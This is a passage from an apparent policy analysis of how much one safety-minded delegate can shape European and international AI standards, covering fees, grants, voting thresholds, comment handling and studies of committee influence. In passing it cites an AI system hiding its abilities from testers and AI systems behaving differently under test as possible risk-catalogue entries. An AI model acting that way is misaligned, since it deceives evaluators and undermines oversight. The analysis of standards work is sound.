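The work also takes years. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, and a delegate working one day a week for that long would spend about 160 days on it, after holidays. Someone who joins late and follows a single draft through its enquiry might need only a quarter of that, but by then other people have probably spotted the most obvious problems.

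Access can be slow too. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months. Other newcomers may get access sooner, and the wait may depend largely on the national body. But a nine-month wait starting in December 2026 would end in September 2027, probably long after the vote on the risk management standard.

Membership fees vary by country. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups asked their economy minister to have the national body, NBN, remove its entry barrier because many organisations could not afford the fee. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. Hybrid and online meetings reduce these costs, but someone who always joins by video misses corridor conversations.

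The time and money required reduce the number of people who would do the work without her, since few can give a day a week to an unpaid task. They also make it more likely that anyone who does replace her works for a large company, for which a fee and a few flights are minor expenses.

### Grants for organisations and experts

The EU pays some of these costs so that companies are not the only ones who can afford to take part. It gives yearly grants to four organisations that represent particular groups in European standards work. The averages below are from the European Commission and cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

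| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Holds the post of convenor of working group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without drafting |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

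The total is about €4.2 million a year. The Commission thinks EU funding mostly offsets what these organisations spend on standards, but accepts that long projects and the cost of taking part remain difficult for them. In its seminar slides, ETUC noted that national bodies hold the votes and that it does not have 34 experts to send, one for each national member of CEN and CENELEC.

None of the four exists to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, so their grants make only some safety points more likely to come up without her. A proposal to protect employees from a faulty monitoring system has a funded sponsor, but a proposal about an AI system that hides its abilities from testers would have to come from a volunteer, an academic, a company or a safety charity.

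Experts can apply to StandICT.eu for an EU-funded fellowship. StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* describes the aim as a lasting pool of European professionals ready to work on standards committees. The Commission has also paid for projects that recruit outside experts from universities, small businesses and societal organisations. The French national body is using EU money to develop training for current and future members of JTC 21.

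Grants are limited, even though places on the committee are not. Giving a fellowship to a safety-minded delegate may leave the runner-up without one, and the runner-up might then drop out. If the delegate would have taken part anyway at her own expense, the grant saves her money but adds no work from her, and the committee may lose the runner-up. If she can't afford to join without the grant, she may add a lot when the runner-up would have worked on something unrelated to safety. She adds almost nothing if both of them would have drafted the same clause.

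## How votes are weighted and when one vote decides

National standards bodies vote on European and international AI standards, and member organisations vote in the American committee. An expert who joins a committee has no vote of her own and can influence her country's vote only through its mirror committee.

### What a draft needs to pass

The European rules in the table come from CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), and the international rules come from the ISO/IEC Directives (2026). The Directives took effect on 5 October 2026, according to the *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) of ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. The American rule comes from INCITS (2021) and may have changed since, because INCITS was taking comments on a revision of its procedures until January 2026.

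| Organisation | Who votes | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | National bodies of 34 countries | At least 55% of votes in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | National bodies of the same 34 countries | More than half of votes in favour, carrying at least 71% of the weighted votes |
| ISO/IEC | National bodies | At least two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
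| INCITS | Member organisations | Under its two-thirds rule, at least two-thirds of yes and no votes, and a majority of all voting members |

Abstentions do not count as votes in any of these organisations. P-members are the countries that have promised to participate actively in an ISO/IEC committee. Other countries may also vote on the later drafts, and their negative votes count towards the quarter.

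Each JTC 21 project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it, CEN or CENELEC. CEN weights each country's vote by population, while CENELEC gives each country a fixed number of points, from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries.

A further rule applies to standards requested by the European Commission, including those for the AI Act. In line with a new EU regulation, CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced that from 9 July 2023 only members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, would decide on this work. The two organisations now count each ballot on it twice, once for all 34 countries and once for the 29 in the EEA. The standard passes if the EEA count passes, regardless of the full count. If only the full count passes, the technical board discusses the draft, and the EEA members settle any remaining disagreement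 by weighted vote, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

An expert in London can help draft an AI Act standard in the working group and write British comments on it, but the British vote can at most send a draft to the board for discussion after the EEA has rejected it. In SC 42, the British vote counts as much as any other country's.

INCITS gives each member organisation one vote, so a one-person consultancy has as much say as a multinational. This is the closest an individual comes to having her own vote. A self-employed safety researcher who is an American citizen or permanent resident could join as a consultant if she pays the fee or gets a waiver, and declares that no organisation that already has a vote is funding her participation. Her vote would help decide the American position, which counts as one national vote in SC 42.

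Trade unions, consumer groups and other partner organisations have no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but a committee that overrides a sustained objection from one of them must record it.

### Consensus and sustained opposition

Chairs are supposed to seek consensus before a vote. CEN and ISO/IEC both define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to consider all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the absence of negative votes, is a stricter test.

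The definition of consensus does not let a delegate block a draft just by holding out. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". An objection counts as sustained only if it is on the record of a meeting and an important part of the interests concerned keeps it up. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection qualifies. If it does not, they note it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail, and the objectors can then appeal.

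If only one safety-minded delegate objects to a draft because it lets companies test their own systems, the leaders can record her objection and move on. If four national bodies and a consumer organisation keep up the same objection, it is much harder to dismiss them as unimportant. The leaders will probably spend meeting time looking for wording that both sides can accept, and a majority in a hurry may concede something to finish. Companies that object to mandatory outside testing can use the same tactic.

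The number of objectors needed to stop a draft, rather than delay it, depends on the stage:

- When JTC 21 cannot reach consensus on whether to send a draft to enquiry, a majority of national members can decide. Each country counts once, so a minority of countries cannot block the draft.
- In SC 42, if the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised committee draft, the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough. Just over a third can therefore hold it up.
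- In a ballot, sustained opposition has no special status and only the thresholds in the table matter. More than a quarter of all votes can stop an ISO/IEC standard. In CEN, it takes more than 45% of the countries voting, or countries with more than 35% of the population.

If two P-members of SC 42 disagree with the chair's decision on how to proceed after the enquiry, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. A delegate who has persuaded her own country to object therefore needs only one other country to object as well, though the other members may still reject her point.

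### The chance of casting the decisive vote

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result, with all other votes fixed. The simplest estimate of how likely this is assumes that everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

On a mirror committee that decides by majority and has 20 other members, a newcomer's vote decides the outcome only if the others split 10 to 10. There are 1,048,576 combinations of yes and no votes among 20 people, and 184,756 of them produce that split. If all these combinations are equally likely, the chance is about 0.18.

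Her country's vote must then decide the result too. If 34 countries have equal votes and a draft needs two-thirds of them, it takes 23 votes to pass. One country's vote is decisive only when exactly 22 of the other 33 are in favour, and the chance of that is about 0.02. Multiplying the two unrounded chances gives about 0.4%, or one ballot in 250.

This example combines the number of countries in CEN with one of ISO/IEC's two thresholds. The full ISO/IEC rule gives a much lower chance, because the limit on negative votes is harder to meet. If 34 countries vote and all are P-members, nine negative votes stop the standard, so it needs 26 in favour. The chance that one country is pivotal falls to 0.16%, and the delegate's own chance to about 0.03%.

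Treating votes as coin tosses also makes close results seem far too common. A draft normally reaches a ballot only after the chair has judged that there is consensus, and by then the committee has dealt with many of the objections. If each of the other 33 countries has a 90% chance of voting yes, the chance of exactly 22 yes votes is about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the coin-toss figure. If each member of the mirror committee also has a 90% chance of approving, the chance of a 10 to 10 split is about six in a million. The delegate would then decide about one ballot in 800 million.

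That is probably too pessimistic, because countries do not vote independently. They read the same draft, and a late objection from the Commission or a large industry could turn many of them against it at once. It may be more realistic to assume that most drafts are almost certain to pass and a few are in doubt. If votes resemble coin tosses on one draft in 20, and the other 19 are never close, the 0.4% becomes 0.02%, or one ballot in 5,000. The one-in-20 figure is a guess.

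The expectation that ballots pass by wide margins is based on how drafts reach a vote. Past results would be a better guide, but outsiders can't easily check them. Under CEN-CENELEC rules, the voting report goes to the members and the technical board, and nobody has to publish it. There seem to be no public country-by-country results for the AI Act standards. A member of a mirror committee could ask her national body for the reports on earlier drafts and count how many ballots were close.

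Mirror committees may not settle a 10 to 10 split by majority either. The ISO/IEC Directives encourage a national body to abstain if its experts have not reached consensus. In that case the newcomer's own vote would not be enough, and she would have to win over most of the ten people on the other side.

### A vote covers the whole draft

Even a pivotal vote would not put her clause into the standard. National bodies vote on the draft as a whole, and neither CEN-CENELEC nor ISO/IEC lets them vote yes on condition that the text changes. If her country wants providers to record near misses, it can approve the draft without that clause or vote against the whole draft.

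So the chance of casting a pivotal vote differs from p1 − p0, the change in a clause's chances if she joins. If her vote stopped a draft, the committee might add the clause and try again, publish a weaker type of document, or abandon the project. If her vote saved a draft, the standard would appear with the clauses it already had.

The threat of a negative vote can help a delegate change a particular clause when other countries would rather change the text than risk losing the ballot. She has to use the threat early, because by the time of the final vote the text is fixed apart from obvious errors and, in CEN and CENELEC, rare technical corrections. While a draft is out for ballot, she can still telephone a colleague in another country, but both sets of rules forbid formally discussing the draft at official meetings or sharing positions through official IT tools. The threat is also stronger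 from a country whose negative vote would be hard to replace.

### Germany and Luxembourg

In CEN's 2026 figures, Germany has 18.3% of the population of the EEA countries that vote (83.5 million of 456 million people), and Luxembourg has 0.15%. Germany therefore counts 123 times as much as Luxembourg in the population test, but each country counts once in the test of how many countries are in favour.

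Germany and France together have 33.3% of the population, and they would need more than 35% to block an AI Act standard. Adding Austria's vote against would be enough, but adding Luxembourg's would not. Luxembourg's vote matters mainly because the number of countries in favour also counts. If all 29 vote, 16 must be in favour, so any 14 can block a draft, even the 14 smallest, which have only 9.5% of the population.

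If all 29 countries decided their votes by coin toss, Germany's vote would decide about 21% of ballots and Luxembourg's about 3%. These approximations take every combination of votes by the five largest countries and treat the smaller countries' combined population as following a bell curve. Germany is about seven times as likely as Luxembourg to decide the result, a far smaller gap than their populations suggest. CENELEC's points give a similar ratio, with 29 for Germany and 4 for Luxembourg.

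To compare two delegates, we also need the size of their mirror committees. A newcomer in Luxembourg would have 28 colleagues, and we assume that one in Germany would have 100. The table shows how often each newcomer would cast the decisive vote if everyone else voted by coin toss and all 34 countries in the ISO/IEC example voted as P-members.

| Ballot | Delegate | Decides national vote | Country decides ballot | Both |
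|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN, AI Act standard | Germany | 8% | 21% | 1.7% |
| CEN, AI Act standard | Luxembourg | 15% | 3% | 0.4% |
| ISO/IEC, 34 countries | Germany | 8% | 0.16% | 0.013% |
| ISO/IEC, 34 countries | Luxembourg | 15% | 0.16% | 0.024% |

These estimates are all too high, for the reasons above, but they are still useful for comparing the two countries. In the CEN ballot, the German delegate is about four times as likely as the Luxembourg delegate to decide the result. Germany's committee would need roughly 1,500 members before its newest member had as little chance as Luxembourg's. Even if the Luxembourg delegate alone controlled her country's vote, she would decide about 3% of ballots, slightly fewer than a German delegate with 20 colleagues.

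Both countries have one vote in the ISO/IEC ballot, so the delegate with fewer colleagues has the advantage. That advantage is less than twofold because the chance of an even split shrinks only with the square root of the committee's size, so having four times as many colleagues roughly halves the chance.

### Whether a small committee gives one person more influence

Joining a small country's committee looks like a poor way for a newcomer to influence weighted European ballots. People sometimes recommend it because these committees have few experts, so one person can do more, and that advice is better for the rest of the process.

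When JTC 21 cannot reach consensus and decides by majority, Luxembourg's vote counts as much as Germany's. Each country should send no more than three delegates to a committee meeting at a time. If countries chose their delegates at random, a member of Luxembourg's national committee would have about a 10% chance of going, and a member of Germany's about 3%. Countries don't choose at random, but someone willing to prepare and travel probably faces less competition in the smaller committee.

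The shortage of experts matters more than either of these. If each of Luxembourg's 28 national delegates followed three of the 83 documents that SC 42 and JTC 21 have under development, the average draft would have about one reader from Luxembourg. A newcomer who knows how to test AI systems might write her country's whole comment on a draft without having to outvote anyone. Without her, Luxembourg might abstain, as ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to do when they lack expertise. In Germany, someone else has probably read the draft already, so a newcomer there would make a difference only if she noticed something her colleagues had missed.

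However, a comment written by one person may have less influence in the working group. If German companies, researchers and trade unions have all agreed on a position, other countries can expect Germany to defend it until the ballot. They may suspect that Luxembourg would drop its position if the person who wrote it left. A small committee is also easier for an opponent to block, since a single company representative may be enough to prevent national consensus.

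Few people can choose freely between countries. INCITS allows only US-based organisations, American public bodies, and American citizens or permanent residents to vote on the US position, and European national bodies usually expect some connection with the country. An expert who has a choice should first consider the stage of the draft. While the working group is still writing, she takes part in a personal capacity, and the best national body is the one that will nominate her soonest. For an AI Act standard close to its ballot, a large EEA country is the better choice if its committee is still open to persuasion. For SC 42, she would do better in a small country that is a P-member and has nobody covering her subject.

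## How comments change a draft

National bodies vote on a draft as a whole, so a delegate who wants one sentence changed has to propose the change in a comment. According to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter, JTC 21's AI risk management standard, prEN 18228, received more than 1,300 comments as a committee draft, which circulates inside the committee before the public enquiry. The quality management standard received more than 1,100 at the same stage and another 1,288 at its enquiry.

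### From comment form to next draft

Suppose an expert in Finland wants providers to record near misses as well as incidents, and thinks the CEN-CENELEC enquiry draft of the risk management standard neglects near misses. She comments on clause 12.2, which covers collecting information before and after a system goes on the market.

CEN, CENELEC and ISO use much the same comment form, a table with one row per comment. Hers might look like this:

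| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Clause 12.2, with the line number |
| Type | Technical |
| Reason | A provider that records only harmful incidents learns of a fault after somebody gets hurt |
| Proposed change | Add: "The provider shall collect information on events that could have caused harm but did not." |
| Response | Blank, for the committee to fill in |

The other types are general and editorial. An editorial comment corrects the text without changing what a company has to do. The enquiry draft has at least one error that such a comment could fix. Its definition of "intended purpose" cites entry 3.3.1, on testing, for the meaning of "AI system", which is defined in entry 3.1.1.

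Her comment goes first to SFS, the Finnish national standards body, probably through a website, since 31 national bodies, or 91% of CEN's members, have an online platform for comments (CEN, 2025). SFS took comments on the draft from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026). The European enquiry opened on 7 May and, if it lasted 12 weeks like the one on quality management, closed on 30 July. That would have left the Finnish mirror committee three weeks after SFS stopped taking comments to decide what to send on as Finland's view. The committee could forward her comment, merge it with another, soften "shall" to "should", or drop it.

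National comment periods vary, and ETUC warns that some countries stop taking comments before the European deadline. In Germany, DIN (2026) lists a comment period from 11 September to 11 November for its German and English edition. That period starts six weeks after a 12-week enquiry would have closed, which may be because German experts had already commented on an English edition that came out in June, or because the European deadline was later than usual.

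Once the comments are in, the project editor proposes to accept each one, accept it with different wording, or reject it with a reason. Anyone in the working group who disagrees with a proposal can send a reconsideration request, which the group discusses at a comment resolution meeting. A proposal that nobody challenges normally stands. The table shows how this went for three drafts last winter, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

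| Draft | Editor's answers sent out | Last day for requests | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | December | 4 January | 7 and 9 January |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | December | 27 January | 28 and 30 January |
| prEN 18274, skills of AI ethicists | 13 January | 10 February | 12 February |

The group's decision goes into the last column of the form, and the accepted changes go into the next draft.

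Organisations with partner status can send comments directly to the working group instead of going through national committees. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to prepare joint comments on the risk management and quality management drafts and sent them this way, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ANEC has also tried working through the national committees. In early 2025 it set up a task force of nine people from eight countries, who were to join their national mirror committees and help draft comments there, ETUC reported. This approach means that identically worded comments can reach the working group from several countries at once.

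### Why ready wording helps

Nobody seems to have published how often JTC 21 accepts comments with and without proposed wording. The comment tables are confidential, so any argument for proposing wording has to be based on how the process works.

Comments that propose specific wording are more likely to change a draft, mainly because the editor has little time for each one. The enquiry on the quality management draft closed on 22 January 2026, and the editor had prepared answers to all 1,288 comments by the time the meeting on disputed comments began on 2 March. Even if the editor worked on them full time every working day in between, that is about 50 comments a day, or just under ten minutes each. That is enough time to check a proposed sentence against the rest of the clause and paste it in. If a comment only complains that the clause is too weak, the editor has to guess what would satisfy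 the commenter and then draft it, which takes longer than rejecting the comment.

The ISO/IEC Directives also favour specific proposals. A country that votes against an enquiry draft must give technical reasons, and it may name the changes that would turn its vote into a yes. The committee then knows that accepting those changes would win the vote, whereas an objection that only calls the draft unsafe gives it no change to accept.

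The wording has to be precise as well as ready. The European Commission later checks, among other things, that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A proposal to keep "appropriate records" of near misses could fail that check even if the working group liked it.

A drafting group can reject a proposal that falls outside the scope of the standard, however well it is worded. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If a safety-minded delegate proposed a maximum failure rate, the group could reject it on that ground alone. She would have a better chance with a sentence on what evidence a provider must have for its own criteria, a subject that already has its own annex in the draft.

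An objection that proposes no new wording can still be appropriate when no single sentence would fix the problem. Nobody could have settled the dispute over the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 by amending one clause. But a delegate who can supply a good sentence alone needs the support of several countries for an objection that broad.

### Why it helps to be in the meeting

Reconsideration requests for the draft on accuracy and robustness were due on 27 January, and the working group began reviewing them the next day. A member could read the other requests that evening and prepare a reply, but someone who depended on a mirror committee that meets every few weeks could not. Requests for the draft on logging and human oversight were due on a Sunday at the end of the Christmas holidays.

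Wording also changes during the discussion. Suppose a company's expert points out that "events that could have caused harm" might cover every wrong answer a system gives. If the delegate who wrote the sentence is there, she can offer a narrower version, such as "events that would have become serious incidents if nobody had stepped in." If she is absent, the group may turn her requirement into a recommendation. In a large group, even those who attend may struggle to be heard. According to ETUC, JTC 21 issued guidance in March 2025 on running meetings with many experts, along with a paper on coping with stress from heavy workloads.

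Most comments never lead to a reconsideration request. The 1,300 comments on the risk management draft led to a little over 400. Even if each request concerned a different comment, about 900 of the editor's answers went unchallenged, so for roughly two comments in three, the first answer was probably final. A delegate's presence matters for the remaining third, which is also where proposals that would cost companies money are likely to be.

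Agreement within a working group also doesn't guarantee that national bodies will approve a draft. On 14 October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft, according to ETUC. The draft then failed at enquiry because too few countries voted in favour, and those that did had too small a share of the population. The national bodies approved the standard only in June 2026, after the group had dealt with the comments.

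That was the first AI Act draft to reach a public enquiry. One failure is weak evidence about the rate, but it suggests enquiry votes are in doubt more often than the one in 20 guessed above for ballots in general.

### The history of the risk management draft

The risk management standard has completed all but the last few steps. Its timeline comes mainly from ETUC's newsletters and a German project record for the CEN-CENELEC draft.

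| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The project began |
| February 2025 | JTC 21 sent a provisional draft to the Commission, which had returned its first assessment by April |
| June 2025 | The committee draft was in an internal ballot |
| September 2025 | The group began to resolve more than 1,300 comments and moved the catalogue of risks into a separate document |
| November 2025 | The group had settled the reconsideration requests on definitions and on the risk management system, and was working on the clause about the process |
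| December 2025 | It completed its review of more than 400 requests and sent the draft to the Commission |
| 7 May 2026 | The public enquiry opened |

The enquiry opened almost 15 months after the due date in the standard's catalogue entry. The task group had also lost its chair, who died suddenly at the end of 2024 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The British national body published the draft for comment on the day the enquiry opened (BSI, *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, 2026), two months before the Finnish deadline and six months before the German one. By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC did not appear to have announced a result. The catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

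An accepted comment can lose its force if the text it changed is later moved out of the standard. The catalogue of risks began as an annex to the standard but was later removed. If an expert had persuaded the group to add, say, AI systems that behave differently under test, her entry would have been removed too. The material probably went into a technical report that Portail Qualité lists as in preparation, "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". A technical report sets no requirements, so a company could ignore the entry and still comply with the standard. The enquiry draft still has an annex of about five pages with examples of hazards, which may include some of the catalogue's entries.

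The scope changed late too. In February 2026 ETUC described a standard that explicitly considered the needs of vulnerable people and covered possible effects on markets and society at large, but added that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the enquiry draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, addresses only organisations that provide AI systems, and doesn't mention vulnerable people, markets or society at large. The clauses may still protect vulnerable people, but a delegate who had relied on the old scope to justify a comment would have needed another argument.

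### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025, the AI Act standards were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes as exceptional and temporary, and says they are meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The boards asked JTC 21 to have small drafting groups "composed of already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed a standard to be published directly after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. In that case, comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, which JTC 21 is to start preparing immediately after publication.

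Two weeks before the October package, the boards paused registration of new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards have gone through enquiry and comment resolution. In November, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits on comment resolution at its Copenhagen plenary. Some experts raised concerns about the boards' decisions, and the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan in response.

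On paper, the package favours people who are already taking part. A newcomer can't join a drafting group reserved for active experts, and she sees its text only when the working group has time for little more than final comments. If she waits for the enquiry and the vote is positive, her comments have no effect on the first version. The time limits also favour people who know the draft well enough to answer a request within a day. For now, she can't start a project on a subject that the Commission's request doesn't cover.

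The effect is probably smaller than that, because every draft still goes to the working group and to a public enquiry. The first enquiry to close after the decision had a negative result, so the group had to deal with every comment before the formal vote, including those from people who had never attended a meeting. Tight deadlines may even help a newcomer who sends a finished sentence, because the group has less time to write its own, but a group in a hurry may also prefer to leave the text as it is.

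The measures also reduced many existing members' influence. Most experts in JTC 21 are not in a small drafting group, so they too became commenters on the six delayed drafts. Except through their contacts, experts with three years on the committee may now have little more say over those texts than someone who joined last spring.

The measures probably make the few people who write the drafts more valuable and a newcomer less so, at least for the first version of each standard. The newcomer's best chance to contribute may be the second version. If the risk management enquiry is positive and the standard goes straight to publication, JTC 21 will begin a revision with a backlog of unanswered comments, and she could take part from the first meeting. But the revision will need its own enquiry and its own citation, and by then companies will probably have built their procedures around the first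 version.

Skipping the formal vote also gives national bodies that care about their comments more reason to vote against a draft at the enquiry, even if they could otherwise accept it. If Finland wants the first version to cover near misses, voting yes may postpone that change for years, while a successful no vote forces the group to consider it now. There is no public evidence on whether this incentive contributed to the failure of the quality management enquiry.

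### How many changes one delegate might make

A delegate can submit many comments and add only a few changes that nobody else proposed. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose she submits 60 comments on a draft and the working group accepts 40% of them, or 24. Suppose also that a quarter of those 24, or 6, were on points nobody else raised. If 80% of those 6 survive later rounds of editing, the published standard contains about five changes that only she proposed.

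The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Number varied | Low value | Changes | High value | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments submitted | 30 | 2.4 | 120 | 9.6 |
| Share accepted | 20% | 2.4 | 60% | 7.2 |
| Share of those raised by nobody else | 10% | 1.9 | 50% | 9.6 |
| Share surviving to publication | 50% | 3.0 | 95% | 5.7 |

With all four numbers at their low values, she makes 0.3 changes, so more likely than not she would change nothing. With all four at their high values, she makes 34. The high case is hard to believe because someone who sends 120 comments will probably have less time to word each one well, and the group will have less patience with them.

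Even 60 comments is a lot for one person. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments, an average of about 38 for each of the 34 national bodies. One person is more likely to reach 60 over two or three rounds than in a single enquiry.

The share of accepted comments that nobody else raised has the widest range in the table and is the easiest to overestimate. A group most readily accepts corrections, like fixing the wrong reference in the definition of "intended purpose", and several readers will usually spot those errors. Suppose 40 of her 60 comments are editorial and 20 are technical. The group accepts half of the editorial comments, and 15% of those accepted are hers alone, or 3. It accepts a fifth of the technical comments, and 75% of those accepted are hers alone, also 3. The total is still 6, or 4.8 after later editing, but only 2.4 of these changes affect what a provider has to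 do.

Following one standard through its enquiry might take her about 40 days, which works out to one technical change for every 17 days of work. She could improve the ratio by leaving typing errors to others and spending her time on comments that need her expertise.

The October measures could reduce the figure again. If she submits all her comments at the enquiry, and the standard has an even chance of then going straight to publication, she should expect 1.2 technical changes in the first version. The rest would wait for the second version, when the working group may judge them differently. If she had sent the same comments on the committee draft a year earlier, the group would have had to answer them before the enquiry opened.

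A delegate can replace some of these guesses with her own results. After one round, the comment table shows how many of her proposals the group accepted and whether another country made the same point. It omits any colleague who read her comment in the mirror committee and decided not to write his own, so it makes her look somewhat harder to replace than she is.

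## What studies and cases show about individual influence

A delegate's comment tables show how her own proposals fared, but little about how much influence other committee members have. Researchers have studied that influence mainly at two organisations with open records: the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, and 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile phone networks.

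### Companies that get their way

Much of this research compares companies. Weiss and Sirbu (1990) studied how voluntary committees choose between technologies and linked a proposal's success partly to the market power of the firms behind it. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed 3GPP's members over time and found that companies that also belonged to outside technical consortia contributed more to new specifications. Companies that had become central to the committees could also shape specifications through change requests, which are formal proposals to amend a text. Mattli and Büthe (2011), in *Setting International Standards*, ask whether technical reasoning or power decides international standards. They focus on trade, where a national product standard can keep foreign goods out, so we can learn little from their work about single delegates.

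Studies like Leiponen's can't easily separate cause from correlation. Suppose one delegate backs ten proposals and eight pass, while a quieter colleague backs ten and four pass. The first delegate may be more persuasive. She may also be better at spotting proposals that are going to pass, or work for a company whose technology everyone already uses. If seven of her eight would have passed without her, she changed the outcome of one.

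Simcoe (2008), in *Standard Setting Committees*, reduced this problem by comparing standards, which the IETF endorses, with documents it publishes without endorsement. Both go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have less reason to fight over an unendorsed document. Simcoe could therefore use the unendorsed documents to estimate how long a standard would have taken without commercial conflict. In 2,601 drafts from 1993 to 2003, he found that each extra percentage point of private-sector participants in a group added five to eight days to the time a standard took. Private-sector participation grew by 30 points in the 1990s, which adds up to about seven months.

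Taken literally, Simcoe's estimate implies that adding one company employee to an evenly split group of 50 would delay its standard by about a week. This is an average over many groups, and Simcoe did not measure whether anyone changed the standard's text.

### The missing names

The best evidence on individuals comes from the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft and announces each one by email. In the early 2000s, when the clerks were busy, they sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al.", which hid some prominent names for reasons unrelated to the authors' ability. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) compared what happened when the clerks hid a working group chair's name with what happened when they hid the names of less prominent authors.

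The table shows approximate publication rates, calculated from the study's simplest model, for 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003.

| Authors of the draft | All names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Include a chair | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Do not include a chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Drafts with hidden names did about 5 percentage points worse even when no author was a chair, probably because many of them arrived in the rush before a meeting. When the hidden name was a chair's, the drop was 11.6 points, so losing the name itself accounts for the other 6.6. This is about two-thirds of the ten-point advantage that a chair's draft had when all the names were visible. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

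A well-known name seems to have helped by attracting readers. The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, and people discussed a chair's draft on fewer mailing lists when the announcement left out the chair's name. But this result is based on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair. When Simcoe and Waguespack also controlled for authors' publication records, the effect of hiding a chair's name fell to about zero, while hiding the name of an author with a long record still mattered. Readers may have been responding more to an author's track record than to the position of chair.

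The same study also covers 1,326 drafts from working groups, which are more like the drafts in JTC 21 because a group had already taken them on. About 47% were published. Drafts with a chair among the authors had an even larger advantage here, but hiding the chair's name made no difference. This suggests that readers were not simply deferring to a name, although someone who compared only the success rates of chairs and other authors could easily have concluded that they were. Chairs may have written better drafts, chosen more promising projects or used their position to move a text along.

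This is mildly encouraging for a newcomer to JTC 21, who probably doesn't need to be well known to have her comments read. But the comparison is loose, because the IETF has no national votes and writes standards that make products work together.

### Who becomes a chair

Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or who they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people over two decades or more. Only 1,286 of them (3%) had chaired a group. The next table compares chairs with everyone who attended between 2014 and 2017.

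| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings attended before | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |
| Years since first meeting | 7.8 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 13.9 |
| Employed by one of the 20 most active organisations | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |

Experience was the main predictor of who got a post. At 3GPP, each extra group meeting a person attended in the previous year made them about 1.8 times as likely to become the group's chair as an otherwise similar colleague. At the IETF, contributions to the group's mailing list and earlier publications also helped.

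Employers also affected who got posts, but more clearly at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, than at 3GPP, where they openly represent their companies. Once Baron and Kanevskaia accounted for experience and for how involved each company was, working for a leading company gave no clear advantage at 3GPP. At the IETF, employees of the five most active companies were still about twice as likely to get a post. One possible reason is that 3GPP has rules on balance, such as one saying that a group's chair and vice-chairs should not come from the same region or group of companies. The IETF has no such rule, and a large company can more easily pay someone to spend months on committee work.

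Experts in JTC 21's working groups also take part in a personal capacity, so a delegate from a small non-profit could face the same disadvantage as an independent engineer at the IETF.

Chairs have to be impartial, and a 3GPP group can dismiss its chair by secret vote for failing to do the job. A safety-minded chair who kept steering discussions towards her own clauses could soon lose her colleagues' trust. She might get more of her own wording into the text as an ordinary member, because she would be free to argue for it.

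Baron and Kanevskaia measured who gets these posts but did not test whether a different chair would have produced a different standard. Headcounts have the same weakness. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counts the people each organisation sends to groups at the W3C, which writes standards for the web, and finds that Google sends many more than any other organisation. It acknowledges that writing, editing and chairing may also have a significant effect on the result.

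### James Gealy and Small Business Standards

AI standards already have at least one safety-minded delegate in several influential posts. James Gealy leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of AI. In May 2026 he had three roles, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), a notice for a podcast recording:

- He was co-editing the European risk management standard, prEN 18228. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* describes him as its co-project leader.
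- He was editing ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
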